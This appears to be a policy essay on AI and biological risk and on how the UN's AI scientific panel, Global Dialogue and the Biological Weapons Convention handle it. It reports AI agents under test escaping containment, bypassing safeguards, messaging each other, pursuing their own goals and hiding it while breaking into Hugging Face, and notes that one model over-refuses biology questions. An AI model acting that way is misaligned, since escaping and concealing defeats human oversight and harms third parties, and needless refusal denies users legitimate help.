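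In the best-known result, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols, or working out why a laboratory procedure has gone wrong. This is worrying because people usually learn troubleshooting through years of practice, and lacking that skill is one of the things that might stop a novice who has only read the literature. The 94% is a ranking against people, not the share of questions o3 got right. The test also measured knowledge, and someone who gets good advice may still carry it out badly with real cells and equipment. However, o3 is now several generations old, so its score probably understates what current models can do.

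The report also describes AI "co-scientists", systems that support researchers and have independently rediscovered unpublished findings. AI agents can now operate both laboratory equipment and biological AI tools. The blogger is sceptical about the co-scientists. The agents seem more relevant to misuse because they can do some of the work that used to require a specialist.

Researchers have also used biological AI models to design the genome of a heavily modified virus, the first such design at the scale of a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people. The result is strong evidence that a model can design a working virus, but much weaker evidence that one could design a working human virus, especially if its developers left such viruses out of the training data, as Evo 2's did. It also provides little evidence of what novices could do, because researchers made this virus.

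Of the highest-performing biological AI tools, 23% have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source, so about 14% of the top tools are both risky and freely available. The numbers behind these percentages may be small (eight tools out of thirteen would give 61.5%), so reclassifying one or two tools could change them noticeably. A wider survey of 375 tools found that only 3% (about 11) had any safeguards. This counts against the idea that specialised AI is easier to govern, although many of the tools without safeguards presumably have no plausible use in a weapon.

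OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with stronger safeguards against biological misuse because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to make biological weapons. The companies took these precautions without first establishing whether the models would help, although some people treat the decision as an admission that they do.

None of these findings directly measures uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than with other resources such as textbooks and search engines. A direct test would give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory tasks and let only one group use the model. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* ends by calling for such studies. People could still dispute the results of a good study, because harmless tasks are only a stand-in for making a weapon, volunteers may be less determined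 than terrorists, and companies may have replaced the model by the time the results come out.

The panel's short statement is reasonably consistent with this evidence. AI seems to be lowering the expertise needed for some steps, such as troubleshooting and running specialised software, and the overall size of the risk is unclear. But the panel writes that AI makes it easier to develop *and deploy* biological agents, and none of the findings above is about deployment, meaning the production and release of an agent in the real world. The statement gives no references, so a reader can't tell whether the panel had other studies in mind or wrote a broad sentence.

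Elsewhere in its report, the panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make decisions but may get it too late to act. Biology is an extreme case, since the clearest evidence that AI can help a private group start a pandemic would be such a pandemic. A useful assessment would have to go beyond calling the risk poorly understood and explain what governments and developers should make of partial evidence.

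### The thematic briefs so far

The Preliminary Report names several subjects for future thematic briefs: the environment, child safety, how well governance instruments work, and the use of AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. Biology is not among them, although the panel says the list is incomplete.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has published two briefs since then, and neither subject was on the list. The first came out on 21 September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's announcement, says that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective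 security", so it does not appear to be avoiding security questions.

The second brief, on how countries can build up their ability to use AI, advises that they don't need the most advanced models and can adapt openly available ones or build narrower systems for particular tasks. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's view that countries can avoid many AI risks this way. That may be true of risks from a country's own use of AI, but not of a pandemic, which would reach countries that had never used the model involved. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* mentions health and agriculture as fields where task-specific AI has brought documented benefits, but doesn't discuss biosecurity.

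The first brief would be a good template for one on biology. It separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it didn't treat uncertainty as a sign of safety either. A biological brief could likewise separate what models have done in tests from what an attacker might do in a laboratory. It could stay within the mandate and still cover the virology benchmarks, studies of uplift, the lack of safeguards on biological tools, and how well data filtering and refusals hold up when people modify a model. It could also explain where developers' definitions of hazard differ and which differences rest on evidence.

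Bengio has already led one review of most of this research, so for such a brief the panel would mainly have to check that review, update it and find enough biologists to advise on it. The break-in at Hugging Face prompted the first brief, but it would be unwise to wait for a biological incident to prompt this one. Anthropic's September account of five scientists' work with Claude might have been reason enough to begin. Governments could also ask for a brief on biology, since the panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from them.

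## How the UN panel writes its reports, and how fast

If governments asked the UN panel for a brief on biology, they could probably have one within a few months. The panel produced its Preliminary Report just under four months after its first meeting. Its first thematic brief came out about nine weeks after the company involved confirmed the incident that the brief describes. The panel can work this quickly because its 40 members approve the text themselves, without waiting for governments to do so.

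### From published research to a finished text

The panel synthesises existing research, mostly papers, benchmark results and company documents. Bengio explained the rest of the process to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members chose seven themes and set up a working group for each: the science of AI; its applications in fields such as health and education; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; individual flourishing and child safety; and governance. Members ranked the groups by how much they thought they could contribute to each.

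This division puts vaccine research in the group on applications and the misuse of biology in the group on security, which also had to deal with hacking and energy use. Members could read every group's drafts and join any group's meetings, so they could have connected the two topics, but no group had the trade-off between them as its subject.

Each working group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule and circulated drafts but had no extra say over the content. The whole panel also met online every week. In April the members met for three days in Madrid, where they settled the report's structure and formed a small editorial group to make urgent decisions. The editorial group had at least one volunteer from each working group. Most members then had two or three meetings a week. The United Nations counts more than 60 online meetings before publication, about one every other day.

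The Preliminary Report doesn't explain how the panel divided the drafting between members and non-members, which the British delegate asked about on 19 June. The panel had help from the secretariat's editors and rapporteurs. Some division of labour is normal, since 40 people with other jobs can't all edit the text, but who drafts it matters because the wording of a cautious sentence can be as important as the evidence behind it.

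At the end, each member read the whole text and either approved or rejected it. A rejection couldn't block publication, but the panel would have stated the disagreement at the end of the report. No member rejected the text. Governments had no such approval step. In the launch transcript, the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, Guterres told journalists that the report was going to every government that morning, the same day it became public.

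### What "broad consensus" means

The panel describes the Preliminary Report as a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". It took the second phrase from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by an earlier group of UN experts, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. That group claimed only a "majority consensus".

The co-chairs have given different accounts of how much agreement a statement in the report needed. Ressa told journalists that the report was "the minimum we all agree on", and has called it the floor of the panel's concern, not the ceiling. Bengio told the General Assembly that seeking consensus sometimes meant reporting what "a sufficient majority" accepted. The two accounts can't both be true of every sentence, and the panel's disclaimer fits Bengio's better.

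The difference affects how to read the panel's statement that the extent of biological risk is poorly understood. If Ressa is right, all 40 members accept at least that much, and some may be considerably more worried. But a few members may think even this overstates the danger if Bengio is right. Perhaps nobody disagreed and the members just had little to say about biology, but readers can't tell which of these is true.

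Tucker and colleagues criticise the panel for playing down disagreements that its mandate requires it to document. They want it to publish its method, including how much agreement counts as consensus and how it treats minority views, and to present competing positions side by side where members disagree. They also ask for calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary for stating how strong the evidence is for each claim.

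Calibrated language would be particularly useful to AI developers. A panel might have high confidence that leaving certain viral sequences out of the training data lowers a model's score on a benchmark, but low confidence that doing so would hinder a trained virologist. A developer could act on the first finding and commission research on the second, but a report that only called the effects "poorly understood" wouldn't help with either.

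They also object that the panel warns against letting developers assess their own models, but relies heavily on figures from developers and people close to them. This is hard to avoid because the developers have most of the data. Still, the panel could, with very little effort, note where each important figure came from and whether anyone outside the company had checked it.

Outside reviewers might have raised these points, but the Preliminary Report seems to have had no formal external review. In June, Bengio spoke of "potentially" setting up a way to consult experts beyond the panel. The reference list shows signs of hurry. One study of medical translation appears three times among the 386 entries, and two consecutive entries are the same paper on chatbot flattery. Two other entries have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one must be wrong. These mistakes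 don't undermine any finding on biology, but a reviewer who caught them would probably also have asked for the missing references on biological misuse.

### Four months for a report, nine weeks for a brief

The panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and released the Preliminary Report 120 days later, on 1 July. According to Ressa, the writing took about a month and a half. The report's figures run through May.

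Even so, the report missed an episode in June, when a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days. Anthropic's customers regained access the night before the panel's launch, so the whole episode fell between the report's last figures and its publication. When a journalist raised it, Ressa could point only to the report's box on an earlier Mythos model. The episode shows why the thematic briefs matter, since no annual report could have kept up with it.

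The first brief concerned the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. The panel found that stopping the incident does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents, and that the people responsible had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

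How long the brief took depends on which date for the hack is used as the starting point. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story, dates the hack to between May and July, while the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates it to 11–13 July. The longer period may include earlier activity inside OpenAI's own systems, since the panel's brief also covers agents that bypassed the testing safeguards and passed messages to one another.

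The panel couldn't have started work before the incident was public. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. The brief came out on 21 September, 67 days after the first report and 62 days after the confirmation. Counting from May gives 16 to 20 weeks, but much of that was the time taken to discover the incident, which the panel can't control.

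The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) describes the brief as an "advance unedited version". The panel published it just as world leaders were gathering for the General Assembly, and had published the Preliminary Report five days before the first Global Dialogue. Diplomatic deadlines draw attention and may even have made the panel faster, but they also mean that it may publish to coincide with these meetings whether or not the text is ready.

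Nine weeks would be too slow for a decision about a single model. SecureBio had 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra and report its findings, and OpenAI released the model four days later. If the panel had begun a 62-day brief when SecureBio got access, it would have finished 40 days after the release. But developers could use the same hazard definition for many models, so it only has to be ready before the next round of training or testing. A nine-week revision would be fast enough for that, unless a new capability made the old definition dangerously incomplete.

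It's uncertain whether the panel can keep this up. The members are unpaid, and Ressa said they had all spent much more time on the work than they expected. Bengio asked governments to fund more meetings like the one in Madrid. In September 2025, before the panel had any members, the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) called a yearly synthesis of AI's risks and opportunities a "monumental" task. The first comprehensive report, due in 2027, will be a better test, because the panel chose a preliminary assessment for 2026 to avoid attempting everything at once.

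### How other assessments compare

Climate scientists and ecologists have done this kind of work for much longer, through the IPCC and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). The International AI Safety Report is newer, and its subject is much closer to the UN panel's.

| Assessment | Time | Who reviews drafts | Role of governments | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
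| UN panel: annual report | One year; the preliminary one took 120 days | The 40 members | None before publication | One report on AI as a whole |
| UN panel: thematic brief | About nine weeks for the first | No published procedure | None before publication | Short assessment of one issue |
| International AI Safety Report | About a year, with interim updates | Senior advisers and nominated representatives | Nominated representatives advise the chair | Long report on the safety of advanced AI |
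| IPBES | About three years | Experts and governments | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve the summary | Long assessment and a summary |
| IPCC | Six to seven years | Experts and governments | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve the summary line by line | Several long reports with summaries |

The figures for the IPCC and IPBES come from the Council on Foreign Relations article by Oweke, the former negotiator. They make the older bodies look slower than they are, because six to seven years is the length of a whole IPCC cycle, which produces several large reports, while the UN panel produced 46 pages. Even after a generous adjustment for this, the IPCC is much too slow for AI, since ChatGPT didn't exist six years before the Preliminary Report came out.

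Oweke acknowledges that the long cycles leave time for extensive review, and he points out that the panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* argues that AI needs faster reporting and a wider mix of expertise than traditional panels have yet developed. The university is not entirely disinterested, as it employs the panel's three editors, but the dates in the table support the argument.

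The International AI Safety Report is the fairest comparison, because Bengio leads both it and the UN panel. The British government commissioned him to chair the report after a summit on AI safety in November 2023. According to the UK Government's official notice, *International AI Safety Report*, an interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The second edition followed about a year later. The interim version took roughly six months, somewhat longer than the UN panel's Preliminary Report, but it was the first attempt at such an assessment and had less earlier work to draw on.

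The chair has a lot of control over this report. Under the rules for its early editions, the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, the chair picks the writers and a group of senior advisers. A separate panel of 31 nominated representatives advises the chair on the content.

One government commissioned the Safety Report, but other governments have a formal way to comment on its text. They have no formal way to comment on the UN panel's text, although the panel belongs to all of them. The Safety Report's chair can also recruit specialists for a particular edition, whereas the UN panel has the same 40 members until 2029. Being able to recruit specialists may help explain why the Safety Report has a whole section on biological and chemical risks and the panel's Preliminary Report has only a few sentences. However, the Safety Report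 covers a narrower subject, so it would probably have had more room for biology whoever wrote it.

### What government approval buys and costs

Every member government of the IPCC has a seat in its plenary, which decides the rules for conflicts of interest, review and approval. Governments help define the questions, and scientists then assess the research and write drafts. Governments and other experts comment on the drafts. Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line until none of them blocks the text. The scientists remain responsible for the underlying assessment, and the summary must be consistent with it.

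A draft summary on AI and biology from a body of this kind might say that leaving viral genomes out of the training data "sharply" reduces a model's ability to design viruses. A country with many open-source developers might want to delete "sharply". Another, with a large vaccine industry, might want to add a clause about lost research, and a third might insist that the finding applies only to the models studied so far. Each request could be scientifically defensible, but together they might leave the sentence so qualified that a developer couldn't tell what to do with it.

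In return, the governments would share responsibility for the wording. A delegate who has spent a week negotiating a finding can't easily dismiss it as the opinion of foreign academics, and a regulator in the delegate's country can cite it with more confidence. Governments also learn the evidence in the process, which is useful because most have few experts on either AI or biosecurity.

The UN panel has nothing like this. If it published a finding on viral data, any government could welcome, ignore or reject it without having to explain why it had changed its mind.

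Besides taking time, approval by consensus lets one determined government hold up a summary. Oweke reports that the IPCC's approval sessions have become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Tucker and colleagues consider line-by-line approval the biggest problem for the IPCC's independence, ahead of funding. On a panel covering biological risk, a state with a secret weapons programme would also have a seat, and it would have good reason to keep some findings vague.

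A hazard definition combines a scientific assessment with a policy choice, so it would make more sense for governments to vote on the policy choice than on the science. Scientists don't need 193 countries to approve their wording before they report how much capability a model loses when developers remove certain training data.

### Should governments have a say?

The lack of a government role was deliberate and contested. In the 2025 negotiations, developing countries asked for a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration and governance, and for a larger part in nominating experts. Wealthier northern countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The northern countries mostly won on the text of the reports, but governments never agreed on detailed rules of procedure, so the panel's co-chairs and any vice-chairs have to work them out themselves.

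Both sides had a reasonable case. Developing countries have few companies or laboratories at the frontier of AI, so an intergovernmental channel is one of the few ways they can influence how experts assess it. The northern countries could point out that any government could use the same channel to try to suppress an awkward finding.

By June 2026 the positions were less clearly divided. At the General Assembly briefing, France, as expected, urged the panel to protect its complete independence. But India, from the developing countries' bloc, also told it to avoid becoming "a forum for political negotiation", and Pakistan stressed scientific independence from both governments and companies. Some of this is diplomatic politeness towards a panel that already exists. Ressa told the delegates that consensus across national lines had been "remarkably easy" on most issues, and that differences between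 nations had not been the hardest part. This weakens the argument that 40 experts need governments to settle their disputes, but gives little indication of whether governments will act on what the experts agree.

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (April 2025) proposed a compromise that would have let governments change a report without letting any one of them block it. This is the Oxford proposal that would also have kept company employees off the main expert committee. Experts would have written the annual report, which would then have needed a two-thirds majority in a council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years. The same majority could have amended the text, and any state on the council could have added a footnote of dissent.

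With 40 states on the council, an amendment would need 27 votes to reach two-thirds, and 14 governments could stop a report from passing. Changing or blocking a report would therefore be much harder than at the IPCC, where one government's objection can hold up approval. Morse and colleagues modelled the council partly on the boards that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy. They argued that AI moves too fast for consensus among governments, and that some political involvement would make governments more likely to use the results.

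In its first year, the panel produced a report in four months. Under this design, waiting for approval from a council that met three times a year could have delayed it by months. The footnotes might also have helped less than their designers hoped. The United States, the most important government to oppose the panel's appointment, objected to the UN's role in AI governance itself, and a footnote about one paragraph wouldn't have resolved that objection. Footnotes might have helped with governments that accept the panel but dislike a particular finding.

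Two other parts of the Oxford design look better in hindsight. The experts would have had a norm of including all credible positions, much like what Tucker and colleagues later found missing. A working group on capabilities and risks would have been asked to agree on a definition of risk, including malicious use, and to suggest thresholds for when a capability becomes dangerous. That task is very close to the scientific side of defining biological hazard.

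The actual panel has no such instruction, but Ressa promised the General Assembly that it would supply definitions. The first thematic brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A brief on biology could define hazard in the same general way, but a developer would need a far more specific definition to build a filter, and the panel hasn't yet tried to write anything that detailed.

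### One body or two?

Other designs focused more on how much a single body should cover. In October 2023, a group that included DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. The panel would be inspired by the IPCC, but experts would lead it and it would focus on what AI can do and what risks it poses.

A safety panel like that would have had much more time for biological misuse than the UN panel, which also covers schools, farms, courts and endangered languages. But the June briefing suggests it might have done badly at the UN. Many delegates asked about development, access to computing power and the gap between rich and poor countries, and India warned that risks should not become the sole focus. A safety panel would have had little to offer these governments, which make up most of the General Assembly. The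 proposal was probably right about where expertise is needed, even if it was unlikely to win votes at the UN, which its supporters weren't necessarily seeking.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argued in 2024 that the UN should run a slow, inclusive assessment with broad political support, while independent experts produced a faster one on the risks of advanced AI. The UN panel now roughly fills the first role, and the International AI Safety Report the second.

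The UN panel has been surprisingly fast, however. Its first report took less time than the Safety Report's first interim version, and it produced a brief on the Hugging Face incident the same summer. The two now differ more in depth than in speed. On biology, the Safety Report has reviewed the studies, while the UN panel, which has the General Assembly's mandate, has made only a short statement.

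The panel's work and the Safety Report also overlap a good deal, and the British delegate asked how the panel would avoid duplication. On biology, some duplication might be useful if the panel had different specialists check the Safety Report's conclusions and presented them to governments that had no part in the original. Merely repeating the conclusions would add little beyond the UN's name. Bengio's prominence in both is also a risk, because agreement between the two reports may look like stronger evidence than it is.

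### Does independence lead to irrelevance?

In his June 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke writes that any body that brings science to governments can lose scientific credibility if governments are too involved in its work, but its findings can become irrelevant to policymakers if it is completely isolated from governments. He argues that the UN panel needs transparent procedures, demonstrable independence and a range of perspectives in its reports to win governments' acceptance.

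The panel has so far been only partly transparent about how it writes its reports. Bengio gave the General Assembly a fairly detailed account of the working groups, the editorial group and the final sign-off, but the only such detail in the Preliminary Report is the number of meetings. Including the rest would have taken little work, since Bengio had already described it in public. A week after the report came out, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a published method.

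The panel is less isolated from governments than its founding rules suggest. Its co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and governments used the first briefing to make requests. The European Union suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, including the malicious use of AI by non-state actors, which would include biological misuse by private groups. Ressa replied with a list of subjects that the panel had already discussed. That list overlapped with the EU's on the environment and child safety but left out malicious use. The panel printed much the same list in the Preliminary Report twelve days later.

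Developing countries may have had more success. Many of them asked for help building their own capacity to use AI, and the panel's second brief was on that subject, although capacity-building hadn't been on Ressa's list. This could be a coincidence, since the panel includes many members from developing countries who presumably cared about the subject anyway.

The developing countries' bloc asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped for practical ones. Bengio answered that the panel makes no recommendations, because doing so would quickly politicise it and make it harder to stick to the evidence. He is probably right, but a finding that filtering viral data works is only useful to a government if someone then explains what a filtering rule would look like, and the panel's members are among the people best placed to do so.

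The panel's isolation hasn't so far kept it from hearing what governments want. At the next briefing, governments can again ask for a brief on malicious use, this time naming biology. But the panel doesn't have to write it, and it hasn't published criteria for choosing its subjects.

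## The Global Dialogue and how findings reach governments

If the UN panel wrote a brief on biological hazard, it could present its findings to governments in two official settings. Its co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and they present the panel's annual report at the Global Dialogue. Governments can respond at both but don't vote at either. The process should produce its first negotiated text in 2027, and that text will probably be quite general.

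### From a report to a decision

The UN General Assembly resolution limits the Dialogue to two days a year, held alongside an existing UN conference and alternating between Geneva and New York. For each Dialogue, the Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and afterwards write a non-binding summary. The resolution lists seven subjects for discussion, from safe and trustworthy systems to open-source software. Biology isn't among them, but the list is open-ended, so the co-chairs could add it.

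The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priority areas for international AI governance. These will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, during the session that opens in September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. The resolution has no rule for what happens if the Assembly makes no decision, but the panel's members are appointed until February 2029, so presumably they would carry on.

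This timetable is tight for a brief on biology. The panel took about nine weeks to produce its first brief, so it would have to start another by the beginning of March 2027 to have it ready for New York, while also finishing its first comprehensive report. The consultations may continue after May, but a brief published in the autumn would probably miss them. The review could also make the panel cautious. A finding that favoured some developers' safeguards over others' might annoy several governments shortly before they discuss the panel's future, although a useful finding would also strengthen the case for keeping it.

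### The first Dialogue

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* also reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. Few discussions of AI have such broad participation. A Costa Rican minister who co-chaired a session cited the panel's figure that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, have no meaningful part in the main international talks on AI governance.

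The Global Dialogue was a poor setting for technical detail. *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations transcript of the opening session, records that each country had three minutes to speak, or five for a head of government or someone speaking for a group, and that the microphones switched off automatically when the time ran out. GDN Online reported that the organisers weren't trying to produce a treaty.

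Each of the panel's seven working groups presented its findings. The speaker for the security group covered cyberattacks, deception by AI systems, synthetic media, energy use and electronic waste. The speaker for the applications group credited AlphaFold with speeding up drug design and vaccine development. Ressa mentioned smallpox only as a word that machine translation had got wrong. No one from the panel spoke about the misuse of biology, though the report on the delegates' chairs had a few sentences about it.

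The Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, had other priorities. Its speaker, Uruguay's representative, called AI "first and foremost a development issue". She asked for permanent programmes to build countries' capacity, paid for by voluntary funding, as well as a Dialogue that leads to practical results and better coordination within the UN. Zambia, speaking for a smaller group of states that focuses on capacity building, made many proposals, including that countries share tools for assessing risk and data from safety tests. Neither statement mentioned biological risk, but shared safety tests could eventually include biological ones.

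China and the United States, whose companies develop nearly all the leading models, had set out opposing positions around the Dialogue's launch in New York in September 2025. At the launch, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). The day before, at the Security Council, the United States had strongly opposed every multilateral initiative on AI governance. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the American think tank CSIS, concluded that this opposition cast doubt on the Dialogue's future. Five months later, the United States voted against the panel's membership.

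The Chinese and US governments would find it hard to agree on a hazard definition, even if they agreed about the biology. China wants every country to have an equal part in decisions, and the United States rejects that kind of process.

### One mention of bioweapons

The session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on 7 July was the obvious place to discuss biological risk. It lasted almost three hours, and the transcript, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, mentions biological weapons once. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, a colleague of Bengio's, said that AI models were becoming useful expert advisers and might lower the barriers to very severe attacks "with bioweapons or other serious weapons". No government raised the subject in that session.

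The limit to non-military matters is an unlikely explanation. Luxembourg's prime minister had talked about military AI in the plenary the day before, and Guterres had called for a ban on "killer robots", without anyone stopping them. More likely, most delegates weren't thinking about biology, and the panel's presentation had given them no reason to bring it up.

The session did show why a shared definition would be difficult. A science adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry said that no two regulators mean the same thing by "high-risk AI". Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an IT company that works in many countries, said that the EU's AI Act and an international technical standard both require transparency, but the standard requires a model's behaviour to be explainable, while the Act requires system logs and other evidence. Infosys had tried to build an AI model to match up such rules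 and found that they don't correspond one to one.

Governments could also easily use "biological hazard" to mean different things. Two governments might both promise to keep hazardous knowledge out of AI models, with one meaning a few methods for making a pathogen more dangerous and the other meaning most of virology. Their disagreement would become apparent only when someone tried to build a filter to exclude that knowledge.

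At the session, Costa Rica proposed that countries work on shared terminology, comparable risk classifications and compatible incident reports before the 2027 Dialogue. The proposal was not about biology, but a definition of biological hazard would fit well into that work. Pakistan objected that a few states and firms set most safety standards, so that these are "exported rather than shared". That objection was not about biology either, but it would also apply to a hazard definition from SecureBio or Anthropic.

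The Dialogue's co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in infrastructure, data and skills still determine who can benefit from it.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life.
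- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring everyone together.

None of the four mentions biology. Several civil-society coalitions wanted the summary to include red lines, meaning uses of AI that governments should rule out. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats as one of these. It was one item in a long list of requests about rights, data and access to meetings, so even the groups that raised biology didn't make it a priority.

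### The call for a framework within a year

At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

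If the testing regime covered biology, governments would need to define the hazard. That makes this proposal the most promising one so far for producing a definition, although the reports of Guterres's remarks don't mention biology.

The responses in Bridgetown were friendly but mostly addressed other subjects. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. The summit's closing declaration asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua doesn't report any government committing to the one-year deadline.

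Companies are divided too. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown in AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. In September, President Trump brought together several top executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation. That approach would be hard to combine with independent international oversight.

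The deadline falls in November 2027, about two months after the Assembly opens the session in which it will review the Global Digital Compact. The common understandings would be a natural first draft of a framework, since governments will be negotiating them anyway. But a year is very little time when the United States opposes the whole process, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, before the deadline.

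### Where the route breaks

The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which still allows them to compare ways of reaching a given goal. For example, if the evidence showed that restricting some answers to verified scientists prevents as much misuse as removing virology papers from training data, and hinders research less, the panel could report this. A developer who wanted to prevent misuse with the least harm to research would then know which to choose. The panel can't tell developers to remove the papers, and it can't choose the goal for them, including the cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable risk.

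The rule applies to the panel's reports, and its members speak more freely. In Geneva, the speaker for the security group called for "rapid coordinated international standards". The next day, another member said that governments should set a risk threshold and ban the deployment of any system above it. Governments that want advice on a threshold could therefore ask individual members, but they would get personal opinions without the authority of a text that all 40 members had approved.

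Somebody else then has to adopt the cut-off, and the Dialogue has no voting procedure. The nearest it has to a formal decision is the common understandings, which governments have to agree on, but these only concern priority areas. At best, governments might use them to name biological misuse as a priority and ask a more specialised body to define the hazard. That would be valuable, since governments have so far given no institution that task.

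Developers have no duty to respond to the panel's or the Dialogue's work. The resolution's only provision on follow-up encourages UN agencies to consider that work in their own capacity-building programmes. The Dialogue's co-chairs could improve on this without new powers by inviting developers to tell the meeting whether they follow the panel's findings and, if not, why.

The Dialogue, like the panel, is limited to non-military matters. Delegates may mention weapons in a speech, but any government can object that a sentence in a negotiated text goes beyond the mandate. The common understandings would therefore have to leave out states' own weapons programmes, as the panel does. Guterres told the delegates in Geneva that the Dialogue was about civilian AI, but that AI "does not respect that line", which is also true of pathogens.

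### Influence without binding force

A finding can change laws and company policies without any of these steps. Japan's representative told the safety session that his country had based its domestic guidelines and its national AI law on the OECD's AI principles, which are broad and non-binding. Japan and the other G7 countries also built on them in the Hiroshima AI Process, which has a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Japan said that about 70 countries and regions had endorsed the Hiroshima principles, and France said that 56 companies had signed up.

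This is good evidence that a standard doesn't have to be binding to become law. It is weaker evidence that the panel's findings could do the same, because the OECD principles and the Hiroshima code describe what people ought to do and were agreed by governments, and neither is true of the findings. Countries can also accept broad principles more easily than a list of viral sequences, because they can interpret the principles in their own way. Before a finding on biological hazard could become law, a body like the OECD or a group of national AI safety institutes would probably need to turn it into a standard.

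A panel member described a joint exercise in which those institutes tested language models with common methods, each country covering different languages, and then compared the results. The institutes could do something similar for biology, using a brief from the panel to choose the methods, although they would have to keep some of the results private.

The session also covered a technical standard that spread without governments. The Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting AI models to other software, went from announcement to almost universal use in about 18 months, according to the head of a company that uses it. He thought it spread because it solved a problem developers already had. But it came out without adequate rules on what an AI system is authorised to do, and developers had to add them later.

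Some developers' models refuse too many biology questions, as Claude Opus 5.5's results on SecureBio's test suggest. A hazard definition that specified which biology is safe to discuss, as well as which isn't, would let developers fix this, and they might adopt it for that reason alone. A definition that only made models refuse more questions would not have that appeal.

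## Scientific advice under the Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC bans states' biological weapons programmes and can therefore deal with them, which the UN panel and the Global Dialogue are not allowed to do. But the convention has no standing group of scientists to tell its members how AI has changed what people can do with biology. Governments have been negotiating over such a group since 2023, and what should be the last week of talks began on 7 December 2026.

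### Why the treaty has no scientific body

The governments that wrote the BWC did not create an organisation to run it. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), by Richard Guthrie, an analyst who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, attributes this to the concerns of the time. It adds that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people had feared, so the treaty has done better than the lack of an organisation would suggest.

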